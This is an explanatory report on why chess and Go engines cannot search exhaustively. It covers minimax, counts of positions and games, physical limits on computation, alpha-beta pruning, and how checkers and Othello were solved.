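# Why chess and Go engines cannot search exhaustively, and whether a human partner can improve on them

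## What does it mean to search a game exhaustively?

In chess and Go, two players take turns, see the whole board and use no dice or hidden cards. Game theorists call these games of perfect information. A chess or Go engine is a program that chooses moves, usually by looking ahead. It tries a move, then the replies to that move, then the answers to those replies. An exhaustive search continues until it has followed every possible line of play to its end, which in principle would give perfect play. Nobody has done this for chess or for Go on the full 19×19 board, but the strongest engines beat every human player while examining a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

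### The game tree and minimax

A position is the arrangement on the board plus any other information the rules require. For chess, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, listed that information in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950): which side is to move, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), the last move (which affects en passant captures), and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move.

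A game tree represents a position as a point, with one branch for each legal move. Each branch leads to a new position with its own branches, and this continues until the games finish. Each complete path through the tree is one game. A ply is a single move by one player, so what chess players call a move, White's turn and Black's together, is two plies. The branching factor is the average number of legal moves in a position, about 35 in chess and 250 in Go. If every position offers *b* moves and every game lasts *d* plies, the tree has *b*ᵈ complete games. This exponential growth makes the trees of real games very large, and Shannon estimated that chess has around 10¹²⁰ lines of play.

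A very small example shows how to get an answer from a game tree. White has two moves, A and B. Black has two replies to each, and then the game is over. A White win scores +1, a draw 0 and a Black win −1.

| White's move | Result after Black's first reply | Result after Black's second reply | What Black will allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Black wants the lowest number, so Black answers A with the second reply and wins, and answers B with the first reply and draws. White wants the highest number that Black will allow, so White plays B, and the value of the starting position is 0. Both of White's moves could lead to a win for White, but neither win affects the value, because Black can avoid it.

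This rule is minimax. At each position the player to move takes the best of the values below, and "best" means maximum for White and minimum for Black. Takizawa (2026), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes it in a single line by always measuring the value V from the point of view of the side to move:

V(p) = the result, if the game is over at p; otherwise the largest of −V(p·m) over all legal moves m.

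Here p·m is the position after move m. The minus sign is there because it is now the opponent's turn, and a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player who moved into it. The formula gives the game-theoretic value of the position, which is the result when both sides play perfectly.

### Why chess and Go have a definite answer

If a game cannot go on forever, anyone with enough time could work out the value of every position by starting from the far end of the tree. The rules fix the results of finished games. A position where every legal move ends the game is a win for the side to move if some move wins, a draw if no move wins but some move draws, and a loss otherwise. Each of these positions therefore gets exactly one value, and the same step then works for the positions one ply earlier, and so on back to the starting position. This procedure, called backward induction,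 shows that in any finite game of this type either the first player can force a win, the second player can force a win, or both can force at least a draw.

Textbooks call this Zermelo's theorem, after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and many wrongly credit him with the backward argument too. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated his 1913 paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found no backward induction in it; the first proof of that kind seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book. Zermelo defined a winning position by the existence of a suitable set of continuations, and he was more interested in how long a win takes. He argued that a win never needs more moves than there are positions, because a longer win would have to visit some position twice, and White could have played on the first visit what worked on the second. Dénes König objected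 that Black need not play the same way after both visits. László Kalmár then repaired the argument by proving that a player who can force a win can do so without repeating any position.

*On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2016) proves the same result without a game tree. It starts from the statement "White has a first move such that, for every Black reply, White has a second move such that, for every Black reply, and so on to the end, White wins." If this statement is true, White has a winning strategy. If it is false, then for every first move by White there is a Black reply such that, for every second move by White, there is a Black reply, and so on to the end, White does not win, so Black has a strategy that never loses. The same argument with the colours exchanged shows that either Black has a winning strategy or White has a strategy that never loses. Together, these two results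 leave only the three outcomes above.

All of this requires the game to end. Under *Article 9* of the laws of the international chess federation (FIDE), which covers draws, a player may claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, or after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. (Amir and Evstigneev treat the threefold draw as automatic, which it is not under these laws.) If neither player claims, the game can continue. But it ends automatically when a position occurs for the fifth time, or after seventy-five moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, and either of these rules is enough to make chess finite.

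The value of a position does not depend on its whole history, even though the repetition rules refer to past positions. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, proved that removing the repetition rules, or tightening them so that a second occurrence is already a draw, leaves the value of chess unchanged. For each position that a player can win, let H be the highest count of moves since the last capture or pawn move at which the player can still force a win. If the player always chooses a move that would win even at that count, every move that is neither a capture nor a pawn move leads to a position with a strictly larger H. Returning to an earlier position would require its H to be larger than itself, so the winning player never repeats a position. The proof keeps the move-count limit fixed, and changing it from fifty to some other number might well change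 the value.

Whether a game of Go must end depends on which rules are used. The Tromp–Taylor rules in *The game of Go* forbid any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board, a ban known as superko, and end the game after two passes in a row. There are finitely many arrangements, so the game must stop. According to KataGo's guide to rule sets, however, Chinese tournaments normally use a simple ko rule, which bars only the immediate recapture that would restore the previous board, so longer cycles can occur. The Chinese rules are inconsistent about this. In the translation that *Superko in KGS Computer Go Tournaments* reproduces, one section forbids any repetition, while another lets the referee declare a draw or a replay in rare cyclic situations. Go has a definite value under any rules that force it to end. The theorem also holds if the rules count an infinite game as a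 draw, a case that *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) mentions as having its own proof.

Nobody knows whether perfect play in chess leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Shannon guessed a draw, based on master games; the world championship match between Capablanca and Alekhine had produced 25 draws in 34 games. But these games are evidence about how strong humans play, and strong players may all be missing the same winning strategy.

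### What "solved" means

Game researchers use "solved" in three senses.

An ultra-weak solution establishes the value of the starting position but may not show how to achieve it. Takizawa's example is Hex, a connection game that cannot end in a draw. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make an arbitrary opening move and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy, but the proof doesn't show what it is. Shannon used a similar argument for a modified chess in which players may pass. If White has a winning move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of a position without a winning move, so White can always get at least a draw. The argument fails in real chess because players cannot pass.

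A weak solution gives a game's value, which is the result under perfect play, and a strategy that secures it from the starting position against any replies. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007. A strong solution gives the value and a best move for every position that legal play can reach. Tic-tac-toe, with 255,168 complete games, is small enough to solve strongly.

The difference between a weak and a strong solution matters when the opponent makes mistakes. Takizawa notes that if the starting position is a draw, a strategy that always draws is a valid weak solution, even if it ignores a win that the opponent's mistake has just allowed. Takizawa proposes semi-strong solving, which fills this gap with less computation than strong solving because it requires exact values only in positions that can arise when one side follows a fixed perfect policy and the other plays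 any legal moves.

Solving a game is different from playing it better than anyone else. A solution is a proof, and it has to hold against every reply, including bad ones. In *Elon Musk argued with Chess.com about AI's ability to completely "solve chess"*, dev.ua reports that part of Musk's case was that the number of intelligent moves is limited. That is a good reason to expect strong play from a program that considers only intelligent moves, but a proof must also show that the moves left out are bad, even when they are easy to refute.

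### Stopping early

An engine that cannot reach the end of the game has to stop early and estimate the result. Shannon's 1950 paper proposed doing this with an evaluation function, a formula that scores an unfinished position. His illustrative version gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, subtracts half a point for each doubled, isolated or backward pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The king counts 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. The score is the player's total minus the opponent's. Minimax then runs as before, using these estimates instead of true results.

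Shannon distinguished two ways of deciding where to stop. A Type A program examines every line to the same fixed depth. He calculated that with about 30 legal moves per position, looking three moves ahead for each side requires roughly 10⁹ evaluations, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at one microsecond each. The play would also be weak, because a program that stops at a fixed depth may stop in the middle of an exchange. If it stops just after White captures a queen and just before Black recaptures, it scores White as a queen ahead.

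A Type B program searches only selected moves. It follows forcing lines, such as checks and captures, until the position is quiet enough for a meaningful evaluation. It uses a second function to choose which moves to explore, with a stricter standard at greater depth. Shannon took the idea from human players. In an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master considered 16 variations and 44 positions in all when choosing a move.

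The four-line tree above shows how either design can go wrong. If the four numbers are estimates, and the −1 under move A is wrong because the position is really a win for White, then A wins by force, but the engine plays B and only draws. If the numbers are right, but a selective engine discards Black's second reply to A as implausible, then A looks like a certain win, and the engine plays it and loses. Shannon warned that the screening must not throw out moves that merely look bad, since a move that leaves a piece open to capture is sometimes very strong.

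According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, Type B was the most popular approach until the 1970s, when faster machines and more efficient algorithms let Type A programs overtake it, and most current programs are closer to Type A with some selectivity added. Much of the efficiency came from alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that provably cannot change the minimax result.

### The engines, and how to measure them

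This report refers repeatedly to six engines. Deep Blue was the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, note that today's best engines are far stronger. Stockfish, a free and open-source chess program, combines alpha-beta search with a neural network that evaluates positions, and has used no handwritten evaluation since version 16.1. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine modeled on AlphaZero, and KataGo is its nearest counterpart in Go. AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo are much closer to Shannon's Type B. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a small, lopsided tree one path at a time, and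 a learned network proposes the moves worth following.

Comparisons between engines are nearly always in Elo points, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system for human chess players. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A player's expected score is 0.5 against an opponent with the same rating, about 0.64 with a lead of 100 points, and about 0.91 with a lead of 400. Players who score better than their ratings predict gain points, and those who score worse lose them. The predictions depend only on rating differences, so adding 1,000 to every rating in a pool would not change them. Ratings from different pools therefore cannot be compared directly, and even within one list, ratings depend on the conditions of play. The Computer Chess Index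 (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3553, 3627 or 3665, depending on how much time the engines have. Its lead over Stockfish 10 is 424 points in the fastest games and 272 in the slowest.

Elo also measures results against a pool of opponents, not closeness to perfect play. Two engines that always draw with each other have the same rating in a pool of two, even if only one of them is perfect. Results can show that an engine is imperfect, though. Engine testers usually play games in pairs, from the same opening with the colours reversed. A perfect player cannot lose such a pair, because whatever the opening is worth to one side, it gets at least that much when playing that side and concedes no more than that when playing the other. In its developers' tests, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18, an expected score of about 0.56, and won more than three times as many pairs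 as it lost. Both versions lost pairs, so neither is perfect.

The strongest chess engine in the world therefore still makes mistakes that matter, at least against opponents of similar strength and under test conditions. How much playing strength does an engine lose by not searching everything, and in which positions? Can a human partner recover any of that loss, or does the human make the play worse overall?

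## How many positions and games do chess and Go contain?

An exhaustive program could visit every position once or play out every game. Popular accounts often confuse these two counts, but there are far more games than positions, because many games pass through the same positions. For example, White can usually bring out both knights in either order and reach the same position. After five moves by each player in chess, there are 69,352,859,712,417 possible sequences of moves but only 85,375,278,064 different positions, an average of about 800 sequences per position.

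### Counting everything on a tiny Go board

The computer scientist John Tromp has done much of the counting for both games. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) starts with boards small enough to count completely. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a string, and the empty points next to a string are its liberties. A string that loses its last liberty is removed from the board, so a position is legal when every string has at least one.

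A 2×2 Go board has four points, each of them empty, black or white, which makes 3⁴ = 81 arrangements. Sixteen of these are illegal because they fill all four points and leave no liberties. Eight others are illegal because one stone sits between two stones of the opposite colour and has no liberty. That leaves 57 legal positions.

Tromp and Farnebäck counted games under the superko rule, so each game is a path that starts at the empty board and never visits a position twice. Passes do not complicate the count, because each path determines where the players must have passed.

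A 1×2 board, for example, has five legal positions, namely the empty board and a single stone of either colour on either point. Suppose Black plays first, on the left. If White then plays on the right, the black stone loses its last liberty and comes off, leaving one white stone. Superko forbids Black from capturing back because that would recreate the earlier position, so the game is over. If Black plays on the right instead of White, both black stones come off and the board is empty again, which superko also forbids. There is one game with no stones played, four with one stone and four with two, for a total of nine.

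| Board | Legal positions | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1×2 | 5 | 9 |
| 1×3 | 15 | 907 |
| 1×4 | 41 | 2,098,407,841 |
| 2×2 | 57 | 386,356,909,593 |
| 2×3 | 489 | about 10⁸⁶ |
| 3×3 | 12,675 | about 10¹¹⁰⁰ |

The last two game counts are estimates from random sampling. Even a 3×3 Go board allows far more games than Shannon's 10¹²⁰ lines of chess.

Which count matters depends on whether the program can remember what it has already worked out. A program with enough memory can store the value of each position and analyse it only once, so its work grows with the number of positions. A program without memory has to repeat the analysis every time a different path leads to the same position. Memory helps less in Go with superko, because the legal moves depend on which positions have already occurred. Even on a 2×2 board, a table of the 57 arrangements is not enough to play perfectly. In chess, the repetition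 rules do not change the value of a position, so a table needs only the position and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. The position counts below leave out that number, and including it would multiply them by about a hundred.

### Chess positions

Shannon estimated the number of chess positions by counting the ways to place all 32 pieces on 64 squares. There are 64!/32! ways to do this if every piece is different. Swapping identical pieces does not change the position, so he divided by 8! for each side's pawns and by 2 for each of the six pairs of rooks, knights and bishops. The result is about 4.6×10⁴², which he rounded to 10⁴³.

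Gourion (2022), in *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams without promotion*, calls this a very rough estimate with errors in both directions. The estimate leaves out all positions with fewer than 32 pieces and all positions with a promoted pawn, but it includes many impossible pawn arrangements. If all 32 pieces are on the board, nobody has captured anything, so no pawn has left its file, and the white pawn on each file must still be below the black one. Two pawns in a fixed order can occupy the six available squares of a file in 15 ways, which gives 15⁸, or about 2.6 billion, arrangements of all sixteen pawns. Placing them freely on the same 48 squares would give about 3×10¹⁶.

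Gourion then worked out how each capture can change the order of the pawns as the number of pieces falls from 32 to 24, and used a simpler bound for fewer pieces. He proved that fewer than 4×10³⁷ diagrams, meaning the contents of the 64 squares, can arise in games without promotion. The other information in a position multiplies the count by less than 300.

Nobody has an exact count of legal chess positions, because settling whether a position is legal requires either a game that reaches it or a proof that no such game exists. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp (2025) estimated the number from a random sample. He constructed a list of about 8.7×10⁴⁵ candidate positions that must include every legal one, and a procedure that converts any number up to that limit into the corresponding candidate, so he could sample candidates by picking random numbers. He drew two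 million. He and others, in particular Peter Österlund, who adapted the code of his chess program Texel, then found a game or a proof of illegality for every one.

About 5.5% of the candidates were legal, after a small correction for positions that appear on the list more than once. Multiplying this share by the length of the list gives an estimate of 4.82×10⁴⁴ legal positions, with a 95% margin of error of 0.03×10⁴⁴. The margin is narrow because the sample contained more than 110,000 legal positions.

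The method depends on having a short list. Each square can be empty or hold one of twelve kinds of piece, so a list of every arrangement has 13⁶⁴ entries, or about 2×10⁷¹. Only about one in 4×10²⁶ would be legal, so a sample of two million would almost certainly contain none. Shortening the list much further is also hard because, as Tromp says, showing that a single position is illegal can take many pages of case analysis.

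Comparing Gourion's bound with Tromp's estimate shows that almost all legal chess positions can arise only after promotions. Even if every diagram without promotion gave 300 different positions, these would make up fewer than one in ten thousand of the total. The other positions look nothing like those in real games, where players rarely promote more than a pawn or two. Shannon's figure is only about a hundred times too small, but this is partly luck, since his formula did not count positions that require promotion.

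### Chess games

Shannon estimated the number of possible chess games from data that de Groot had collected on master play. A typical position had about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give 30 × 30 = 900 possibilities, or about 10³. A typical game lasted about 40 moves before one player resigned, which gives (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ lines of play. In his 1994 doctoral thesis, the Dutch computer scientist Victor Allis used 35 moves per position and 80 plies, which gives about 10¹²³.

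Shannon concluded that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. This is correct but understated, because checking 10¹²⁰ lines at that rate would take about 3×10¹⁰⁶ years.

The 10¹²⁰ figure counts lines of typical length, and it counts two lines separately even when they pass through the same positions. It leaves out all longer games and the play after a resignation, which a program would have to follow to the end. It is therefore not the number of possible chess games, though people often quote it as if it were.

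François Labelle, in *The longest possible chess game*, estimated the number of all possible games. The 75-move rule limits a game's length, but each pawn move or capture restarts the count. The players can make 16 × 6 = 96 pawn moves and 30 captures. Eight of the pawn moves must also be captures so that the pawns can get past each other, which leaves 118 restarts. At 75 moves each, minus 1.5 moves because the players have to change which side does the restarting, the longest game lasts 8,848.5 moves, or 17,697 plies.

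Labelle argued that no long game can average more than 84.3 legal moves per ply, and 84.3¹⁷⁶⁹⁷ is less than 10³⁴⁰⁸². He got a lower estimate of 10²⁹²⁴¹ by sampling very long games in a computer simulation.

These numbers depend heavily on the rules. If only fivefold repetition ended games automatically, a position could occur four times, and the maximum game length would rise to about 2×10⁴⁵ plies. Labelle mentions an old estimate by Hardy of 10^(10⁵⁰) possible games. Hardy gave no reasoning. Some people think the figure is a misprint, while others think he meant chess without a limit on moves between captures.

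### Go positions

Legality is much easier to check in Go than in chess, because a Go position is legal if every string has a liberty, and players can reach any such position from the empty board. Sampling therefore worked early on. In 1992, Achim Flammenkamp posted simulation results on an internet newsgroup showing that about 1.2% of the 3³⁶¹ arrangements on a 19×19 board are legal, or about 2.09×10¹⁷⁰.

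*The Number of Legal Go Positions* (Tromp, 2016) gives the exact number of legal Go positions, which is about 2.08×10¹⁷⁰. There are too many arrangements to check one at a time, so Tromp and Farnebäck's method fills the board point by point and keeps only the information that affects later points. This is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones.

A board with a single row shows the idea. Fill it from left to right. What can come next depends only on the last point, which may be empty (E), hold a stone whose string has a liberty (S), or hold a stone whose string still needs one (N). If E, S and N also stand for the number of ways to reach each condition, then adding one more point gives

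new E = E + S + N

new S = 2E + S

new N = S + N.

The first line holds because an empty point can follow anything, and it gives a liberty to an adjacent string that lacked one. The second line holds because a stone of either colour has a liberty if it follows an empty point, and a stone that follows a string of its own colour with a liberty joins that string. The third line counts strings that still need a liberty. A stone starts such a string if it follows a string of the opposite colour that has a liberty, and it extends one if it follows a string of its own colour that still needs a liberty. The method excludes a stone that follows a string of the opposite colour that still needs a liberty, because it would leave that string without any.

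| Points filled | E | S | N | Legal positions (E + S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 19 | 22 | 12 | 41 |

The totals agree with the earlier table. Each new point costs a few additions, while a list of all arrangements would triple in length.

On the full board, the program has to track the 19 most recent points, which of their stones still need liberties and how those stones connect. This gives up to 363 billion conditions instead of three, and the program updates a count for each one at each of 361 steps. The calculation ran from March to December 2015 and took more than 250,000 processor-hours and 30 petabytes of disk traffic. Each additional line on the board multiplies the work by about five, so the work grows exponentially with the board's width but not with its area.

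Tromp split the calculation into nine independent jobs. Each found the remainder when the answer is divided by a different number close to 2⁶⁴, and together the nine remainders determine the answer. An error in any job would have thrown the result far off, but the result matched a formula that Tromp and Farnebäck had derived from smaller boards. In that formula, each extra point multiplies the number of legal positions by about 2.976, slightly less than the factor of 3 without the liberty rule. Over 361 points, this small difference and a further reduction for the board's edges leave only 1.2% of arrangements legal.

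The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Shotwell (2016), in *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go*, notes that a 13×13 Go board has about that many legal positions and the full 19×19 board has more than 10⁹⁰ times as many.

### Go games

Allis estimated that a typical Go game between experts lasts about 150 plies, with about 250 choices at each, which gives 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰, possible games. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length. With 211 plies, the average for professional games, it rises to about 10⁵⁰⁶.

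The number of possible games is far larger than the number of positions, because players who cooperate can make a game last extremely long. *A Googolplex of Go Games* (Walraet, 2016) shows how to do this without repeating a position. The players use the stones on one half of the board as a counter. As long as the counter shows a value that has never appeared before, nothing they do on the other half can recreate an earlier position. They set up a new value on the other half, then fill the old half with stones and capture them all. The two halves then swap roles, and the process repeats. Three points in the centre record which half is the counter.

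In the simplest version, each half of the board has 160 points for the counter, which gives 2¹⁶⁰ readings and a game of about 10⁵¹ moves. Walraet then ran smaller counters inside the larger ones and allowed any legal arrangement as a reading, which extended the game to more than 9×10¹⁰⁴ moves. The players can vary the order of many of these moves, so the number of possible games exceeds 10^(10¹⁰⁴), which is more than a googolplex, or 10^(10¹⁰⁰). A later version of the paper, co-written with Tromp, raised this lower bound to 10^(10¹⁰⁸).

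Tromp and Farnebäck had already proved an upper bound. A game can leave each position at most once, and on average fewer than 361 moves lead out of a position. The number of games is therefore at most 361 raised to the power of the number of legal positions, which is less than 10^(10¹⁷¹). They also proved that no game on a board with at least two rows and two columns can visit every legal position, so the true number is probably well below this bound.

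### How deep a full search gets during play

A program that examines 100 million positions per second can examine 4×10⁹ in 40 seconds, a reasonable time for one move. If it considers every legal move in chess, there are 35⁶ ≈ 1.8×10⁹ lines at six plies and 35⁷ ≈ 6.4×10¹⁰ at seven, so it can complete about six plies, or three moves by each side. In Go, there are already 250⁴ ≈ 3.9×10⁹ lines at four plies, so it can complete only four, or two stones by each side.

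The depth the program can search changes somewhat over the course of a game. At the start of chess, White has only 20 legal moves and there are 3,195,901,860 sequences of seven plies, so the program could finish seven plies. If it remembered the positions it had already searched, it could finish an eighth, because the sequences of eight plies lead to fewer than a billion different positions. On an empty Go board, which has 361 points, it could finish only three plies.

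Faster hardware helps little. Each additional ply multiplies the work by about 35 in chess and 250 in Go, so a machine a million times as fast would see about four plies further in chess and two or three further in Go. A common Go tactic called a ladder, in which one player chases a string diagonally across the board, can take dozens of plies. Beginners can work one out because almost every move is forced, but a program that examined every other move as well would not get past the first few steps.

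### Time, storage and the limits of physics

A program with no time limit could try to go through every position instead. Suppose it handles 10¹⁸ positions per second, about the number of arithmetic operations the fastest supercomputers perform. It would need about 1.5×10¹⁹ years to go through the 4.8×10⁴⁴ legal chess positions once, or roughly a billion times the age of the universe.

Considering only sensible moves would still leave too many games to search. With three sensible moves at each ply, an 80-ply game has 3⁸⁰, or about 1.5×10³⁸, lines of play. Checking them all at the same speed would take almost five trillion years.

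Shannon also considered a "dictionary" that lists the correct move for every position. Recording only whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss takes two bits per position, so a complete chess table needs about 10⁴⁵ bits. At one bit per atom, that is about 4.5×10¹⁹ kilograms of silicon, less than a thousandth of the mass of the Moon. Nobody can build a memory that large, but no law of physics seems to rule it out.

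In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Seth Lloyd calculated that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang. He derived these limits from the universe's density and age, using the fact that a system's energy limits how many operations it can perform per second and its entropy limits how many bits it can store. If gravity can also store information, the storage limit rises to about 10¹²⁰ bits, though Lloyd cautions that an exact account would need a quantum theory of gravity.

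| What to enumerate | Number | Time at 10¹⁸ per second | Compared with Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, legal positions | 4.8×10⁴⁴ | 1.5×10¹⁹ years | 2×10⁷⁵ operations available for each |
| Chess, lines of 40 moves | 10¹²⁰ | 3×10⁹⁴ years | one operation available for each |
| Go, legal positions | 2.1×10¹⁷⁰ | 7×10¹⁴⁴ years | too many by a factor of 10⁵⁰ |
| Go, games of 150 plies | 10³⁶⁰ | 3×10³³⁴ years | too many by a factor of 10²⁴⁰ |

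Shannon's number equals Lloyd's only by coincidence. The important difference is between the numbers of positions in the two games. No foreseeable machine could go through every chess position, but doing so would use only a tiny fraction of the operations Lloyd's limit allows. Going through every Go position would exceed that limit even at one operation per position, and a full table would not fit in the universe's memory, whether or not the estimate of that memory includes gravity. Symmetry barely helps. Tromp (2016) pointed out in *Number of Go positions computed at last* that treating positions as the same when they differ only by rotation, reflection or colour swap divides the count by only about 16.

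In the same discussion, Robert Jasiek asked whether the number of legal positions gives a useful clue to how hard Go would be to solve. Tromp replied, "No clue, literally". The count measures the work of visiting every position, but proving the result of perfect play may require only a small part of them.

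## Can a game be solved without visiting its whole tree?

### Large trees with short proofs

A game with an enormous tree can have a very short proof. A thread on the Online Go Server's forum, *The huge game tree complexity of Go is meaningless*, gives the example of a game called "first to claim the centre". Two players take turns placing stones on a 99×99 board, stones are never removed, and whoever takes the centre point first wins. The players could fill the other 9,800 points before anyone takes the centre, in any of 9,800! orders, so there are more than 10³⁴⁸⁶⁰ possible games, compared with about 10³⁶⁰ for Go games of typical length. But the first player can win immediately by taking the centre, which solves the game.

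Hex, which people do play seriously, can be proved a win for the first player without examining any positions. As explained earlier, the first player could take over any winning strategy the second player had, so the first player must have one. The argument takes the same few lines for an 11×11 board as for a 1,000×1,000 board, but nobody knows the winning strategy on large boards.

Shannon's argument for chess with passing also works for Go, where players may pass. If White had a winning strategy, Black could pass on the empty board and use it instead, and if White passed too, the game would end in a tie. So Black can always get at least a tie. The argument fails under tournament rules, which give White a few points, called komi, to make up for moving second. With komi, passing doesn't put Black in the position White started in.

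The size of the trees is therefore not enough to show that chess and Go cannot be solved in practice. That conclusion also requires that neither game has a structure that shortens the proof far enough. Nobody has proved this, and the main evidence for it is that nobody has found such a structure. In *Is there any project coming to solve chess?* (2023), a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, Ronald de Man, who writes programs that solve chess endgames and posts as syzygy, argued that chess lacks the mathematical regularity that a short proof would need. He thought it far more likely that White has an ingenious win that humans and engines have all overlooked than that a short argument proves a draw. Another participant expected Go to be solved before chess, because its rules are simpler and more likely to give it a usable structure.

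Considine (2024), in *Compressed Game Solving*, points out that people lose interest in a game once a trick solves it too easily. Nim, for example, has a simple rule that gives both the winner and the right moves. As a result, the games people still argue about are mostly the ones without a known trick.

### Alpha-beta pruning

A solver can skip most of the tree even without a trick. The four-line tree from the start of this report shows how. White chooses between A and B. Black's replies to A lead to +1 and −1, and Black's replies to B lead to 0 and +1.

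Suppose the program examines B first. It finds 0 and +1, so B is worth 0, because Black will choose the draw. It then turns to A and happens to try the reply that leads to −1. A is therefore worth −1 or less, which is worse for White than the draw from B. The other reply to A cannot change this, so the program skips it and finds the value of the starting position from three of the four lines.

The order in which the program examines moves matters. If it starts with A, it finds that A is worth −1, and then that Black's first reply to B leads to 0. Because 0 is better for White than −1, the program still has to check whether Black's other reply to B is stronger, so it examines all four lines.

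In a deeper tree, the program carries two numbers, alpha and beta, down each branch. Alpha is the result White can already be sure of, and beta is the lowest result Black can already hold White to. When the program can prove that a position's value lies outside this range, it stops searching that position. White or Black would avoid the play that leads there, so alpha-beta always gives the same value as a full minimax search.

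Pruning works best if the program tries the strongest moves first, but it has to guess which those are before searching them. The course notes *Best-Case Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* recommend scoring the position after each move with the evaluation function and sorting the moves by score. According to the notes, the best case is reasonably close to what usually happens.

### The smallest possible proof

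Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out the best case exactly in 1975. If every position has *b* moves and every game lasts *d* plies, any search of this kind must examine at least

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

complete lines, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With three moves per position and three plies, that is 9 + 3 − 1 = 11 lines out of 27.

The formula adds up the lines needed for two proofs. To show that White can get at least a certain result, the program needs one good move for White in each position that arises, but it must consider every reply by Black. White's moves add no branches, so the number of lines is *b* raised to the number of Black moves. To show that White can get no more than that result, the program needs one good move for Black each time and must consider every move by White. The two sets share exactly one line, in which both players make their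 chosen moves, so the formula subtracts 1 to avoid counting it twice.

In the small tree, White's strategy is to play B, and both lines that start with B are needed to show that White gets at least 0. Black's strategy is to answer A with the reply that leads to −1 and B with the reply that leads to 0. These two lines show that White gets at most 0. The draw after B is in both sets, so the two strategies together need only three lines.

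A proof tree is the part of the game tree needed to prove the game's result. White's half contains one move for White in each position where White is to move, and every legal reply by Black. If White can force a win, this half is enough, because no result is better than a win. Proving a draw requires both halves, to show that each player can avoid losing.

With 35 moves per position and 80 plies, chess has about 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³, lines of play. The formula reduces this to about 2 × 35⁴⁰, or 10⁶². For Go, with 250 moves per position and 150 plies, the formula gives about 10¹⁸⁰, still far more than Lloyd's limit of 10¹²⁰ operations for the whole universe.

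For chess, 10⁶² is not the final figure either, because the formula counts lines separately even when they reach the same position. The figure is more than 10¹⁷ times the number of legal positions, so a program that stores its results can merge most of these lines. No similar formula gives the size of a proof after merging, and the only evidence comes from games that people have solved.

A semi-strong solution, which also shows how to exploit every mistake, need not cover many more positions. Takizawa proves that in the ideal case it requires at most on the order of *d* × b^(d/2) positions, so the extra factor is roughly the length of the game. In an experiment with Connect Four, which used an existing strong solution to put the best move first every time, the semi-strong solution covered 1/9,074 of the positions that legal play can reach.

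### Checkers and Othello

Checkers has about 5×10²⁰ positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that perfect play leads to a draw. The project began in 1989.

The team worked from both ends of the game. Working back from the end, they calculated the exact result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes. The rules of checkers force players to capture when they can, so pieces disappear quickly and most lines of play soon reach a position in this database.

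A managing program stored the top of the proof tree, nearest the starting position, and decided which positions to work on next. It sent them to other programs, which first ran an alpha-beta search with Chinook, the group's checkers program, for about 15 seconds. If that did not settle a position's result, they spent about 100 seconds on a proof-number search, which estimates how many more positions must be settled to prove each branch and always works on the branch that looks easiest to prove.

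The proof needed only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three plies. The opening move from square 12 to square 16 shows why. To prove that this move does not win for Black, the team needed to find only one good answer for White. They chose the move from 24 to 19 and then had to consider all seven of Black's continuations. One loses for Black, and for the other six it was enough to show that Black gets at most a draw, without working out their exact values.

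The stored tree has about 10⁷ positions, each of which required a search of about 10⁷ more, for a total of around 10¹⁴. The team also estimated that a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search without any database would have to examine about 10²¹ positions, even under assumptions they called unreasonably optimistic. That is ten million times more than the proof took.

Othello is much larger, with about 10²⁸ positions, but a game lasts at most 60 moves because every move fills a square. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) showed that it is also a draw. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, counting mirror images once, and spent ten seconds estimating each one with the Othello program Edax. From these, an algorithm picked 2,587 positions and predicted a result for each. If all the predictions were right, the starting position had to be a draw.

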